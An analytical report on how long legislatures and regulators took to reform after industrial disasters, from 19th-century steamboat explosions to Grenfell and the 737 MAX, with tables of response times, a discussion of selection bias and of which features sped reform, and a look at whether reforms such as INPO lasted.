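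Countries responded differently to the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling the drug as a sleeping pill in 1957 and withdrew it in late November 1961, when doctors linked it to birth defects. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

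The United States had never approved thalidomide, although the American licensee had given it to about 20,000 patients in trials. Congress nevertheless tightened the drug law on 10 October 1962. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, at first with a voluntary licensing scheme, and passed the Medicines Act in October 1968, which took effect in 1971. West Germany, where the harm was greatest, did not adopt a licensing law until August 1976, and the new system started in 1978, according to BfArM's *History*, an account by the German drug regulator. The laws came 10 months after the withdrawal in the United States, 83 in Britain and 177 in West Germany.

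### Aircraft and housing

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people on board. Congress created a temporary Airways Modernization Board in August 1957 and the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on 23 August 1958. Reform had begun before the collision. According to *Air Law*, a law review comment on the 1958 Act, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser on aviation facilities in February 1956. The adviser proposed an independent agency in 1957, but a bill was introduced only after two more collisions, between military and civilian aircraft, in the spring of 1958. The law came 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision but only about three months after the last one.

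Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the FAA kept it out of service for nearly 20 months. Congress enacted a law in response on 27 December 2020, 26 months after the first crash and 22 after the second, but created no new regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes how the law changed the FAA's certification of aircraft, including its practice of delegating checks to manufacturers' own employees.

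On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. In November 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes in England. The Building Safety Act of 28 April 2022 was a larger reform and created a Building Safety Regulator. Owners of existing high-rise blocks had to register their buildings with the regulator by 1 October 2023, more than six years after the fire.

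### All the cases on one measure

The table below uses the same clocks as the earlier tables. "About" marks a date known only to the year, in which case the count runs to 1 July of that year. If a narrow first step came before the main reform, as after Piper Alpha and Grenfell, the table shows the main reform. A dash means there is no clear date.

| Disaster (responding country) | Date | Immediate deaths | First institution | Law | Force |
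|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moselle (US) | Apr 1838 | about 150 | none | 2 | 5 |
| Grover factory (Massachusetts) | Mar 1905 | 58 | about 27 | about 27 | about 39 |
| Republic (US) | Jan 1909 | about 6 | none | 17 | 29 |
| Triangle fire (New York) | Mar 1911 | 146 | none | about 15 | – |
| Titanic (US, then international) | Apr 1912 | about 1,500 | about 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Sulfanilamide (US) | Oct 1937 | over 100 | none | 8 | 8 |
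| Grand Canyon (US) | Jun 1956 | 128 | 13 | 26 | 30 |
| Thalidomide (US) | Nov 1961 | no firm count | none | 10 | 14 |
| Thalidomide (Britain) | Nov 1961 | no firm count | about 19 | 83 | 117 |
| Thalidomide (West Germany) | Nov 1961 | no firm count | – | 177 | 193 |
| Flixborough (Britain) | Jun 1974 | 28 | none | 100 | 103 |
| Seveso (European Community) | Jul 1976 | 0 | none | 71 | 102 |
| Three Mile Island (US) | Mar 1979 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 24 |
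| Bhopal (US) | Dec 1984 | up to 3,500 | about 7 | 22 | 43 |
| Bhopal (India) | Dec 1984 | up to 3,500 | none | 18 | 36 |
| Chernobyl (international) | Apr 1986 | about 30 | 37 | 5 | none |
| Piper Alpha (Britain) | Jul 1988 | 167 | 33 | 52 | 65 |
| Exxon Valdez (US) | Mar 1989 | 0 | none | 17 | 69 |
| Deepwater Horizon (US) | Apr 2010 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| Fukushima (Japan) | Mar 2011 | 0 from radiation | 18 | 15 | 28 |
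| Rana Plaza (Bangladesh) | Apr 2013 | 1,134 | 1 | 3 | 29 |
| Grenfell Tower (England) | Jun 2017 | 72 | 58 | 58 | 76 |
| Boeing 737 MAX (US) | Oct 2018 | 346 | none | 26 | – |

The 23 times to law are 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 18, 22, 26, 26, 27, 52, 58, 71, 83, 100 and 177 months. The median is 17 months, but half of the responses took between 8 and 52 months, so the median is a poor guide to any single case.

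Only 12 responses included a new institution with a clear date. The median time for these was 17.5 months (1, 7, 9, 13, 15, 17, 18, 19, 27, 33, 37 and 58). The median of the 20 times to force was 33 months (5, 6, 6, 8, 14, 24, 28, 29, 29, 30, 36, 39, 43, 65, 69, 76, 102, 103, 117 and 193).

| Measure | Cases | Median | Range | Median without the two fastest | Median without the two slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
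| Time to first institution | 12 | 17.5 | 1–58 | 18.5 | 16 |
| Time to law | 23 | 17 | 2–177 | 18 | 17 |
| Time to force | 20 | 33 | 5–193 | 37.5 | 29.5 |

Dropping one or two cases therefore hardly changes the time to law, and neither does keeping only one response per disaster, whether the fastest or that of the country where the harm occurred. The time to first institution depends more on judgement about which bodies count. The median falls from 17.5 months to 14 if West Germany's reactor ministry counts as the first institution after Chernobyl and the interim drilling bureau as the first after Deepwater Horizon.

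The time until the main requirement took effect is the least certain of the three because it depends on which requirement is treated as the main one. For Grenfell, the ban on combustible walls took effect after 18 months and the duty to register existing blocks after 76. Treating the ban as the main requirement would lower the median from 33 months to 29.5.

### Accidents that changed little

These medians show how long reform took when it happened. To estimate how often accidents lead to reform, we also need to count those that didn't, including several steamboat accidents.

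The steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people. A member of the House promptly introduced a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill died soon after leaving committee. Congress passed no steamboat safety law for another fourteen years.

The Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people. The House asked the Treasury secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boilers. Its researchers spent five years on experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. In 1832, Congress failed to pass a bill that would have funded federal inspections and banned building up steam in a stopped boat without enough water in the boiler. Langlois and colleagues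 say the Institute's study influenced the 1838 law, which passed eight years after the explosion.

The deadliest maritime disaster in American history happened on 27 April 1865, when the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. It was carrying more than 2,400 people upriver, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Shortly before, a boilermaker had wanted to make a bigger repair but gave in to the crew and patched the boiler. The 1852 law already covered unsafe boilers, so the obvious gap was in enforcement, which the law had left to local officials. Congress put inspection under a central service on 28 February 1871, 70 months after the disaster.

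In the 1930s companies sold the drug dinitrophenol, which killed some users and blinded others. When the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, asked for a stronger law after the sulfanilamide deaths in 1937, he pointed out that dinitrophenol was still killing and blinding people. The dinitrophenol deaths had not got the bill through Congress, so the drug's time to law is "none", even though the 1938 Act passed only a few years after it went on sale.

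Earlier sections described three more cases. The Argo Merchant oil spill and the Davis-Besse valve failure led to no law, and Parliament took more than five years to legislate after the Sea Gem drilling rig sank in 1965.

| Accident | Date | Deaths | First institution | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna (US) | 1824 | 13 | none | none |
| Helen McGregor (US) | 1830 | about 60 | none | none |
| Sultana (US) | Apr 1865 | over 1,700 | 70 | 70 |
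| Dinitrophenol (US) | 1930s | no firm count | none | none |
| Sea Gem (Britain) | Dec 1965 | 13 | none | about 66 |
| Argo Merchant (US) | Dec 1976 | 0 | none | none |
| Davis-Besse (US) | Sep 1977 | 0 | none | none |

Adding these seven to the 23 responses raises the median time to law from 17 months to 26 and lowers the share with a law within five years from 19 out of 23 to 19 out of 30. Neither new figure is a good estimate, because the seven are not a random sample and it would be easy to find more. If the list had about two dozen such accidents instead of seven, the median outcome would be no law.

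### How disasters get onto the list

People usually compile lists like this by starting with a well-known law or regulator and looking for the disaster behind it, so every case they find ends in reform. Accidents that led to no reform are harder to find because no agency's official history mentions them.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), from a research group that studies the future of AI, is a careful example. It defines warning signs as key events that activists use to argue that a technology is dangerous, and adds that the policies enacted afterwards matter to the industry for decades. An event therefore has to have led to policy, more or less, to fit the description. Of its twelve entries, ten record some change in policy or institutions. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy it calls unclear, and the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a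 laboratory, after which it found no significant policy change. (In May 2025 President Trump restricted federal funding for some of the riskiest research on viruses.)

Some of the ten successes are also weaker than they look. AI Impacts attributes the same 1974 law to two scandals over medical experiments, at Willowbrook and Tuskegee. It attributes Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops to both mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, although it rates the relevance of both as low. It also lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments adopted the convention in March 1985, and the scientists who found the hole published their paper that May. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a much better candidate. AI Impacts warns that it did not read all its sources thoroughly, and it never presents the list as a sample.

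*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites sulfanilamide, thalidomide and the Grand Canyon collision to show that many industries came under strict oversight only after serious incidents. These cases are reasonable evidence that oversight tends to come only after a disaster, but they cannot show how often disasters lead to oversight, because that would require also counting the disasters that didn't.

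The steamboat record makes it possible to start with the accidents and count the laws that followed. Langlois and colleagues estimated the rate of boiler explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, for each year from 1825, along with the distance people travelled. Multiplying the two gives about 75 explosions and 650 deaths between 1825 and 1837, before Congress had passed any safety law. By the end of 1852, there had been about 240 explosions, and Congress had passed two safety laws.

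That rate is too pessimistic for major disasters, since the average explosion before 1838 killed about nine people and few would have expected Congress to respond to each one. The 19 out of 23 in the main table is too optimistic, for the reasons above. A better estimate would need a list of every accident above a set size in a given industry and period, compiled without regard to what followed. Matejova's count of major oil, mining and nuclear disasters comes closest among the works discussed here, but it tracks public protest rather than laws, so it can't replace the figure in the table.

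## Which features of a disaster and its industry went with fast reform?

Congress passed a law ten weeks after the Moselle explosion, while West Germany took almost fifteen years to pass a drug licensing law after thalidomide. Three works help explain such differences: a comparison of what Congress paid attention to after four kinds of disaster, a study of how House members voted after five, and a book of case studies on regulation after crises. Comparing their findings with the 23 dated responses gives a modest result. Laws came sooner where somebody had drafted a proposal before the disaster. Speed also varied a lot by country, but hardly at all with the number of deaths.

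### Why Congress learned more from earthquakes than from hurricanes

Birkland tested his idea of the focusing event on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why some disasters attract far more political attention than others. Birkland (2005), *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture on this work, explains attention with five variables: news coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many people and groups come forward to discuss it, and the tone of what they say about existing policy.

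These variables explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes. Birkland argues that this is because there is more politics in earthquakes, and he cites what witnesses discussed in congressional hearings. In hearings about a particular earthquake, they mostly discussed disaster relief, but in hearings about earthquakes in general, they mostly discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses discussed relief in both kinds of hearing. Earthquakes therefore had a group of specialists with something to propose even when there had been no recent earthquake.

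That group had taken decades to form. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, while local boosters were still denying the danger. Structural engineering gradually became a separate discipline from the 1930s. In 1933, the year of the Long Beach earthquake, California passed the Field Act, which required better school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, the state passed laws on mapping fault zones in 1972 and hospital safety in 1973, and Congress created the national earthquake programme in 1977.

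Congress did not create a comparable programme for wind damage until 2004. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that changed state policy as much as the earthquakes had. Andrew wrecked southern Dade County in Florida and exposed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of the building code and insurers' vulnerability to huge losses.

Earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways besides specialists. Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane but not an earthquake, which makes earthquakes more frightening. Large earthquakes kept striking California, while hurricane damage was spread along a long coast. Engineers can do much to protect a city from earthquakes, but protection from hurricanes relies on unpopular limits on where people may build. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and comparing two hazards cannot show which did.

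Birkland calls policy on natural disasters a "policy without publics", because technical experts promote it and few voters organise around it. Oil and nuclear power do have publics. Environmental groups and companies were already fighting over both before the best-known accidents, and each side tried to control the explanation of what had gone wrong. After the Exxon Valdez spill, a great many groups joined the argument over whether to blame an act of God, a drunken captain or government interference. Few groups got involved when a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, which Birkland attributes to the company having few allies. The amount of political conflict after an industrial accident therefore depends partly on who had organised beforehand, which has little to do with how bad the accident is.

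### How House members voted after five disasters

Attention in hearings may not lead to votes. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tracked how individual members of the House of Representatives voted on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002. The votes came from the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that picks the important votes each year and identifies the pro-environment side. Fifteen of the votes came soon after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez spill and dealt with the same subject as the disaster. Kahn compared each member's votes on these fifteen measures with that member's other environmental votes in the same year.

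Members of Congress were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster votes than on other votes, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters shocked politicians into supporting regulation. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, against a usual absence rate of 9.8 per cent. Kahn suggests that some opponents of regulation preferred not to vote against it while their constituents were watching.

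Kahn's main explanation is that the proposals changed. The typical sponsor of an ordinary environmental bill took the environmental side in 57 per cent of votes over a career, compared with 73 per cent for the typical sponsor of a disaster bill. Greener members seem to have seen an opportunity and asked for more than their colleagues would accept. Kahn checked this on the votes up to 1998 for which he knew the sponsor. Support was 3.3 points lower on the disaster votes before he allowed for the sponsor's record. Afterwards the gap was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, so on average disasters changed the proposals much more than they changed members' views.

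The average combines very different results for individual events. Members were 15.1 points more likely to take the environmental side on bills that followed Love Canal and 27 points less likely on bills that followed Chernobyl. Support was also lower after the Exxon Valdez spill. After Bhopal, Democrats were 6.5 points more likely to take the environmental side and Republicans were 16.1 points less likely.

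Kahn could test this more directly with nuclear liability, because the House voted on the issue before and after both reactor accidents. In December 1975 it rejected a proposal to remove the $560 million limit on what the industry would pay after an accident. In July 1987 it voted on raising the limit. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting the stricter position to opposing it, and five switched the other way.

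Members who raised a larger share of their donations from corporations responded less to disasters. Kahn could match donation records to 53 per cent of the members. A member who received nothing from corporations was 5.7 points more likely to take the environmental side on a disaster bill than on other environmental bills that year. Each additional 10 points in the corporate share of a member's donations reduced this difference by 7.5 points, so by Kahn's estimates it would disappear at a corporate share of only about 8 per cent. Companies may give to politicians who are already inclined to resist new rules after an accident, so the money may not have caused the votes.

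The study is good evidence about contested proposals but weaker evidence about whether Congress acts at all, because the scorecard mostly leaves out measures that nearly everyone supported. One example is an extra $5 million to train inspectors after Three Mile Island, which the House approved by 350 to 10. Another limit is that the scorecard includes a few votes only loosely connected to the disaster. One of the four votes that Kahn links to Three Mile Island was on cancelling an experimental reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, which President Carter had been trying to stop for three years.

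After the Three Mile Island accident, a disclosure requirement won more support in the House than a limit on construction. On 29 November 1979, a month after the Kemeny report on the accident, the House voted 217 to 161 to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report which reactors met its safety rules. The same day it rejected a six-month freeze on new construction permits by 254 to 135, although the commission had already stopped issuing them. After Bhopal, Congress also found it easier to require disclosure than prevention.

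Kahn's counts of news stories and hearings give a rough idea of how long reformers have. *New York Times* coverage of each disaster fell to about zero within three years. Three Mile Island came up in congressional hearings 52 times in 1979–80 and three times in 1987–88. Seventeen of the 23 dated responses produced a law within three years, and the other six took more than four. One would expect this gap if a law that doesn't pass while attention is high has to wait for another opportunity.

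### Significant and cosmetic reform

A vote count does not distinguish weak laws from strong ones. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues' 2017 book *Policy Shock* examines how regulation changed after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from gestures that masked inaction to reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

In the conference talk *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change. They include how much effort the government had already put into reforms that opponents had blocked, how severe the harm was, whether there were clear villains and victims, and how persuasively people told the story of the crisis. Another is "proximity," meaning whether people think the same thing could happen to them. Proximity depends on similar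 technology and institutions as well as distance, so the leak at Institute, West Virginia, made Bhopal feel closer to Americans. The last factor is a series of crises, which adds political pressure and gives reformers time to improve their ideas.

At the same conference, Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, added surprise to the list. People judge an event against the level of risk they are used to, so a disaster may cause more scandal in a safer society.

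Balleisen also said that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, much longer than the median time to law of 17 months. This is mostly because he included the time it takes to work out causes and put complicated policies into effect. His examples were the Dodd–Frank Act and the Basel III banking rules, which followed the financial crisis of 2007–10. Fast reform can also be shallow. He asked whether Deepwater Horizon had produced only limited or cosmetic change, though its first binding rules came after six months, faster than most in the table.

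The book's cases cannot show that any of these factors causes reform. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, the editors say they studied crises after which regulation typically changed, so they had few cases without reform to compare. They mention crises outside their sample, such as American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, that they think may have produced no significant regulatory change. They also note that Congress set up its acid rain programme in 1990 without a crisis.

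Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, started from banking laws instead of crises. She took 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010 from a government list, and found that ten were passed during a financial crisis or in the two years after one. Her estimates imply that the odds of such a law passing in a given year were nearly four times as high during and just after a crisis. The crisis laws also contained more regulation. However, one of her three crises lasted from 1984 to 1991, and Congress would probably have passed some banking laws in those years anyway.

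### Eight features against the dated cases

The research suggests eight features to test against the accidents in the earlier tables. For each feature, some accidents fit the expected pattern and others don't.

| Feature | A case that fits | A case that does not | What the feature goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many deaths | Titanic: US law in 3 months | Sultana: 70 months | Neither a law nor an institution |
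| Visible victims and a firm to blame | Sulfanilamide: 8 months | Thalidomide in West Germany: 177 months | A law, weakly |
| A ready proposal | Chernobyl: treaties in 5 months | Argo Merchant: no law | A law |
| An existing body able to act | Deepwater Horizon: rules in 6 months | Flixborough: 100 months | Narrow rules, but no new regulator |
| Few firms with shared liability | Three Mile Island: INPO in 9 months | Rana Plaza: many brands, an inspection agreement in 1 month | An industry safety body |
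| An independent inquiry | Piper Alpha: new regulator 5 months after the report | Deepwater Horizon: no independent safety authority | Both, though later |
| Repeated accidents | Grand Canyon: law 3 months after the last collision | Steamboats, 1825–37: about 75 explosions, no law | A law |
| Industry opposition, expected to slow reform | Grover factory: manufacturers' complaints, 27 months | Piper Alpha: operators in favour, 52 months | Weaker content, not clearly a later date |

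Deadlier disasters did not clearly lead to faster reform. The earlier table gives a death toll for 20 of the 23 responses, all except the three to thalidomide. The median time to law was 16.5 months for the ten responses to disasters that killed at least 100 people immediately, and 17 months for the other ten. Five responses in the deadlier group led to a new institution, compared with six in the other. The only hint of an effect is that the three slowest laws among the 20 followed accidents with fewer than 100 deaths.

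*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study covering 85 countries, also found no link between disasters and reform. It compared the number and severity of floods, storms and other hazards in each country in 2007–11 with the country's own long-term average, then checked whether its disaster policy had improved by 2011–15. Policy improvement had very weak, slightly negative correlations with the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. The governments graded their own progress on a scale of one to five, and a flood has no manufacturer to blame, so the finding may carry over only partly to industrial accidents.

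Having a firm to blame does not distinguish the fast cases well either, because nearly all the industrial disasters in the table had one. Congress passed a law within eight months of the sulfanilamide disaster, which had an obvious culprit and many child victims. West Germany took 177 months, although thousands of children had visible injuries and there was a single manufacturer to blame. Blame probably helps attract attention, and Kahn estimates that the *New York Times* published about 308 more stories a year mentioning oil spills in 1989–91 than the amount of oil spilled would predict. But the laws that followed sulfanilamide and the Exxon Valdez created no new regulator, perhaps because voters who blame one company want to restrain or punish it and give little thought to how the government should supervise other companies.

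The clearest difference in speed was linked to whether a suitable proposal existed before the disaster. In six cases reformers already had a bill, draft rule or model law close to what governments adopted: the Moselle, sulfanilamide, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez, Deepwater Horizon, and the American response to Bhopal. The median time to law was 7 months for these six and 26 months for the other 17. The American response to thalidomide is a borderline case, because Senator Estes Kefauver had a drug bill before Congress when the scandal broke. Counting it with the six raises their median to 8 months and leaves the other median at 26.

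If proposals made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But with eight features tested, the chance of at least one such result is about one in five even if none of the features matters. Hindsight may also inflate the result, since historians have more reason to look for an earlier proposal when a law passed quickly. The Argo Merchant spill and the dinitrophenol poisonings each happened while a bill was waiting in Congress, and neither got the bill passed. New institutions were about as common with a ready proposal (three of six cases) as without one (nine of 17).

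An existing body with the power to make rules can act without waiting for a legislature, but it may choose not to. Three of the dated laws were rules that officials made under general powers, and they took 6 months after Deepwater Horizon, 17 after Three Mile Island and 100 after Flixborough. British ministers got that power two months after the Flixborough explosion but did not use it for another eight years. Existing bodies also tend to make new ones seem less necessary. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress had the Coast Guard write the new rules, and after Deepwater Horizon the Interior Department's quick action probably made a statute seem less urgent.

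The best evidence that firms need a shared interest in one another's safety comes from the chemical industry. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one American chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed a body to regulate itself. Firms therefore had something to gain from organising even without a law that made them pay for one another's accidents. But the chemical industry's programme relied on self-assessment, while nuclear operators, who also faced a regulator that had stopped licensing new plants, accepted inspection.

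Having few firms is neither necessary nor sufficient for an industry to organize its own inspections quickly. Boeing has only one rival of its size in large airliners, but no industry inspection body followed the 737 MAX crashes. Clothing has many competing brands, yet within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, brands agreed to fund inspections of their suppliers. Unions were parties to that agreement and customers could punish individual brands, which may have pressed the brands to cooperate, somewhat as shared liability did for the nuclear operators.

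A disaster in an industry with few firms can also lead to little growth in government. Kahn argues that regulation grew least after disasters in industries with few sites to supervise, such as nuclear power, or where fines could change how existing companies behaved. Love Canal was the exception. The Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion on some 1,500 waste sites by 2000, because the polluters had abandoned them and nobody else would clean them up. By comparison, the division that collected the toxic release reports introduced after Bhopal received $6.6 million of the agency's $8.37 billion budget in 2004.

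Independent inquiries take time, and their effect depends on whether those in power have committed to act on them. Lord Cullen's inquiry took up 28 of the 33 months between the Piper Alpha disaster and the opening of Britain's new offshore regulator, but ministers accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Powerful legislators led New York's commission after the Triangle fire, and it got most of its bills passed. The American commissions on Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon reported much faster than Cullen, but the government rejected the regulatory structure each proposed. An inquiry therefore affects the design of a new institution more than the chance that one is created. Balleisen raised the alternative of a permanent investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board or the Dutch Safety Board, which would at least save the weeks or months needed to set up an inquiry.

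Repetition seems to matter most when the second accident resembles the first and comes soon after it. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and Congress had no bill for a new aviation agency until two more collisions followed the one over the Grand Canyon. According to Johnson (2017, *America's Industrial Accident Investigators*), explosions at two oil refineries, Chevron's and ExxonMobil's, together led California to overhaul its rules. Steamboat explosions were also similar and frequent, but most killed few people, and Congress tolerated them for more than a decade. Nohrstedt and colleagues found no effect of repetition in the 85 countries they studied. Reform in cases like the Grand Canyon also looks slow when the time is counted from the first accident.

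Industry opposition affects what a law contains more clearly than how soon it passes. After years of resistance from the American Petroleum Institute, the 2010 rule on offshore safety management drew on the institute's voluntary practice. Kahn's finding that corporate donations were associated with votes against the more ambitious proposals fits this pattern. Chemical companies fought the right-to-know law, but it was enacted within 22 months of Bhopal. Cooperation does not guarantee speed either. British offshore operators supported the main reforms after Piper Alpha, but the regulations still took 52 months.

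### The country and the limits of 23 cases

Wiener's list also includes the political system in place before the crisis, which is not a feature of the disaster or the industry. Among the 23 responses, the political system separates the fast ones from the slow ones better than any of the eight features do. All 13 American responses produced a law within 27 months. The six that took more than four years were British, West German or European Community.

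Some of this comes from which reforms the table counts. For Piper Alpha and Grenfell it uses the main reform, although Britain had taken narrower steps within about a year and a half of each disaster. For the United States after Bhopal it uses the disclosure law, which came after 22 months, rather than the prevention law, which came after 71 months. But counting the first British steps would still leave four slow responses, all European. European governments might move more slowly for procedural reasons. British ministers often wait for an inquiry, and the European Community needed unanimous agreement to adopt the Seveso directive.

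The difference between countries also weakens the strongest result among the eight features, the link between having a proposal ready and faster reform. Five of the six cases with a ready proposal were American, so they would probably have been fairly quick anyway. Among American responses alone, the median time to law was 8 months with a ready proposal and 17 without one. That gap is still sizeable, but with only 13 cases, chance would produce one like it about a fifth of the time.

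A few dozen cases cannot separate features that occur together. Eight features, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, but there are only 23 responses, several of them to the same disaster. Three Mile Island combined few firms, a strong regulator, shared costs, a presidential inquiry, a film about a similar accident, and an organised opposition. INPO's formation may have depended on all of these or only one or two, and no other accident in the table had the same combination with one feature missing.

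Thalidomide is the closest case to a controlled comparison, because the same drug prompted reform in three countries and their response times can be measured from the same month. The less harmed countries acted sooner. The United States, which had never approved the drug, acted first, and West Germany, the worst harmed, acted last. But the United States already had a bill in Congress and an agency that reviewed new drugs before sale, while West Germany had to build its licensing system from scratch. The countries' political systems also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors.

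## Which reforms lasted, and did they make industries safer?

The median time to law measures how soon a reform arrives, but not whether it lasts or works. A reform has survived if the body or rule still exists with its original powers, and it has had an effect if accidents fell because of it. A reform can do one without the other, since a safety body that requires nothing of its members can last for decades without preventing an accident, and a government can repeal a rule that was working.

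This section follows four American reforms to 2026: INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body; the well control rule that the Interior Department issued in 2016 after Deepwater Horizon; the Center for Offshore Safety, which the American Petroleum Institute (API) set up in 2011; and the chemical accident prevention rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to strengthen after a 2013 explosion in Texas.

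### INPO and the reactor start-ups

INPO has lasted best. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant was still a member in April 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on INPO to oversee much of the training of operators and maintenance staff. NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

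INPO's effect on reactor safety is harder to judge. Every utility joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC's new requirements and the utilities' mutual insurer also came at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate from INPO's.

The record suggests that reform made American nuclear power safer. The country's power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for roughly 4,500 since. Three Mile Island is the only meltdown of a full-sized commercial reactor in the United States. If the risk had never changed, there would be about a one in ten chance of that meltdown falling in the first 500 reactor-years. But this calculation can't separate the effect of INPO from that of the NRC.

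Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Shutdowns are not accidents, but the finding helps explain why members stay. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. So a utility can save money by following INPO's advice even if it would never have had an accident.

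Government enforcement dropped in the 1990s, which might have shown how much INPO could do without a strict regulator. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a critical history of nuclear regulation, reports that a Republican Congress moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half and that the agency's fines and citations had fallen markedly by the end of the decade. No reactor melted down afterwards, but that could mean either that INPO was enough or that plants had improved and earned fewer fines.

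The industry also had a very near miss. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

INPO now has to decide what to do about companies that have never run a reactor. In April 2026, nine companies were taking part in an Energy Department pilot programme for advanced reactors, and only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join, perhaps that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another company in the pilot, said it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said newcomers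 had not seen INPO's benefits and were more likely to regard it as red tape.

This is a warning sign more than a breakdown. The supplier programme had 11 members, including several newcomers outside the pilot, and INPO was talking to a dozen more companies. Many start-ups are years from generating electricity. But the NRC was planning fewer inspections at power plants, which Nieh justified partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. A start-up that stayed out of INPO could benefit from lighter inspection without joining the system meant to make it safe.

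### The well control rule under three presidents

The Interior Department has changed, or proposed to change, the well control rule under each president since Barack Obama. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* tracks the changes. In April 2017, a year after the rule was issued, President Trump ordered the department to reconsider it. The department issued a looser version in May 2019, after reports that officials had already granted 1,700 waivers from the original. Environmental groups sued. President Biden ordered a review on his first day in office, and a revised rule took effect in October 2023.

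In 2025 the second Trump administration called for that version to be suspended, revised or rescinded, according to a table of planned rules from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE 2025). The bureau's February 2026 proposal was much milder. Operators would get 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and they would have to submit the qualifications of their outside inspectors only if the bureau asked. BSEE (2026) told tribal governments in a letter that the proposal would not change how the equipment has to perform.

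Although the 2019 revision was contested, it left about four-fifths of the 2016 provisions unchanged, according to the Interior Department. The rule has therefore survived in a reduced form. Its reporting requirements have changed back and forth more than its engineering requirements.

The agency that enforces the rule has changed more than the rule itself. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the safety bureau with the leasing bureau to form a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The two had been separate for less than fifteen years. Two days before the order, leading Democrats had asked for an investigation of the reorganization (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). An earlier secretary had separated the bureaus by order, and Congress had never written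 the separation into law, so Burgum could reverse it with another order.

An expert committee judged in the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) that the offshore reforms had improved safety overall. It pointed to the new regulator, compulsory safety management programmes, stricter well control and the retirement of more than 1,800 old shallow-water wells. The committee relied on judgement because the number of well-control losses each year was too small and variable to show a trend, and the industry's safety data were too immature to support a numerical estimate of risk.

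### The Center for Offshore Safety

The Center for Offshore Safety has survived too, although it has never had much power. The presidential commission on the spill wanted the government to require drillers taking new leases to join a safety institute or accept audits. The government did not, so membership stayed voluntary.

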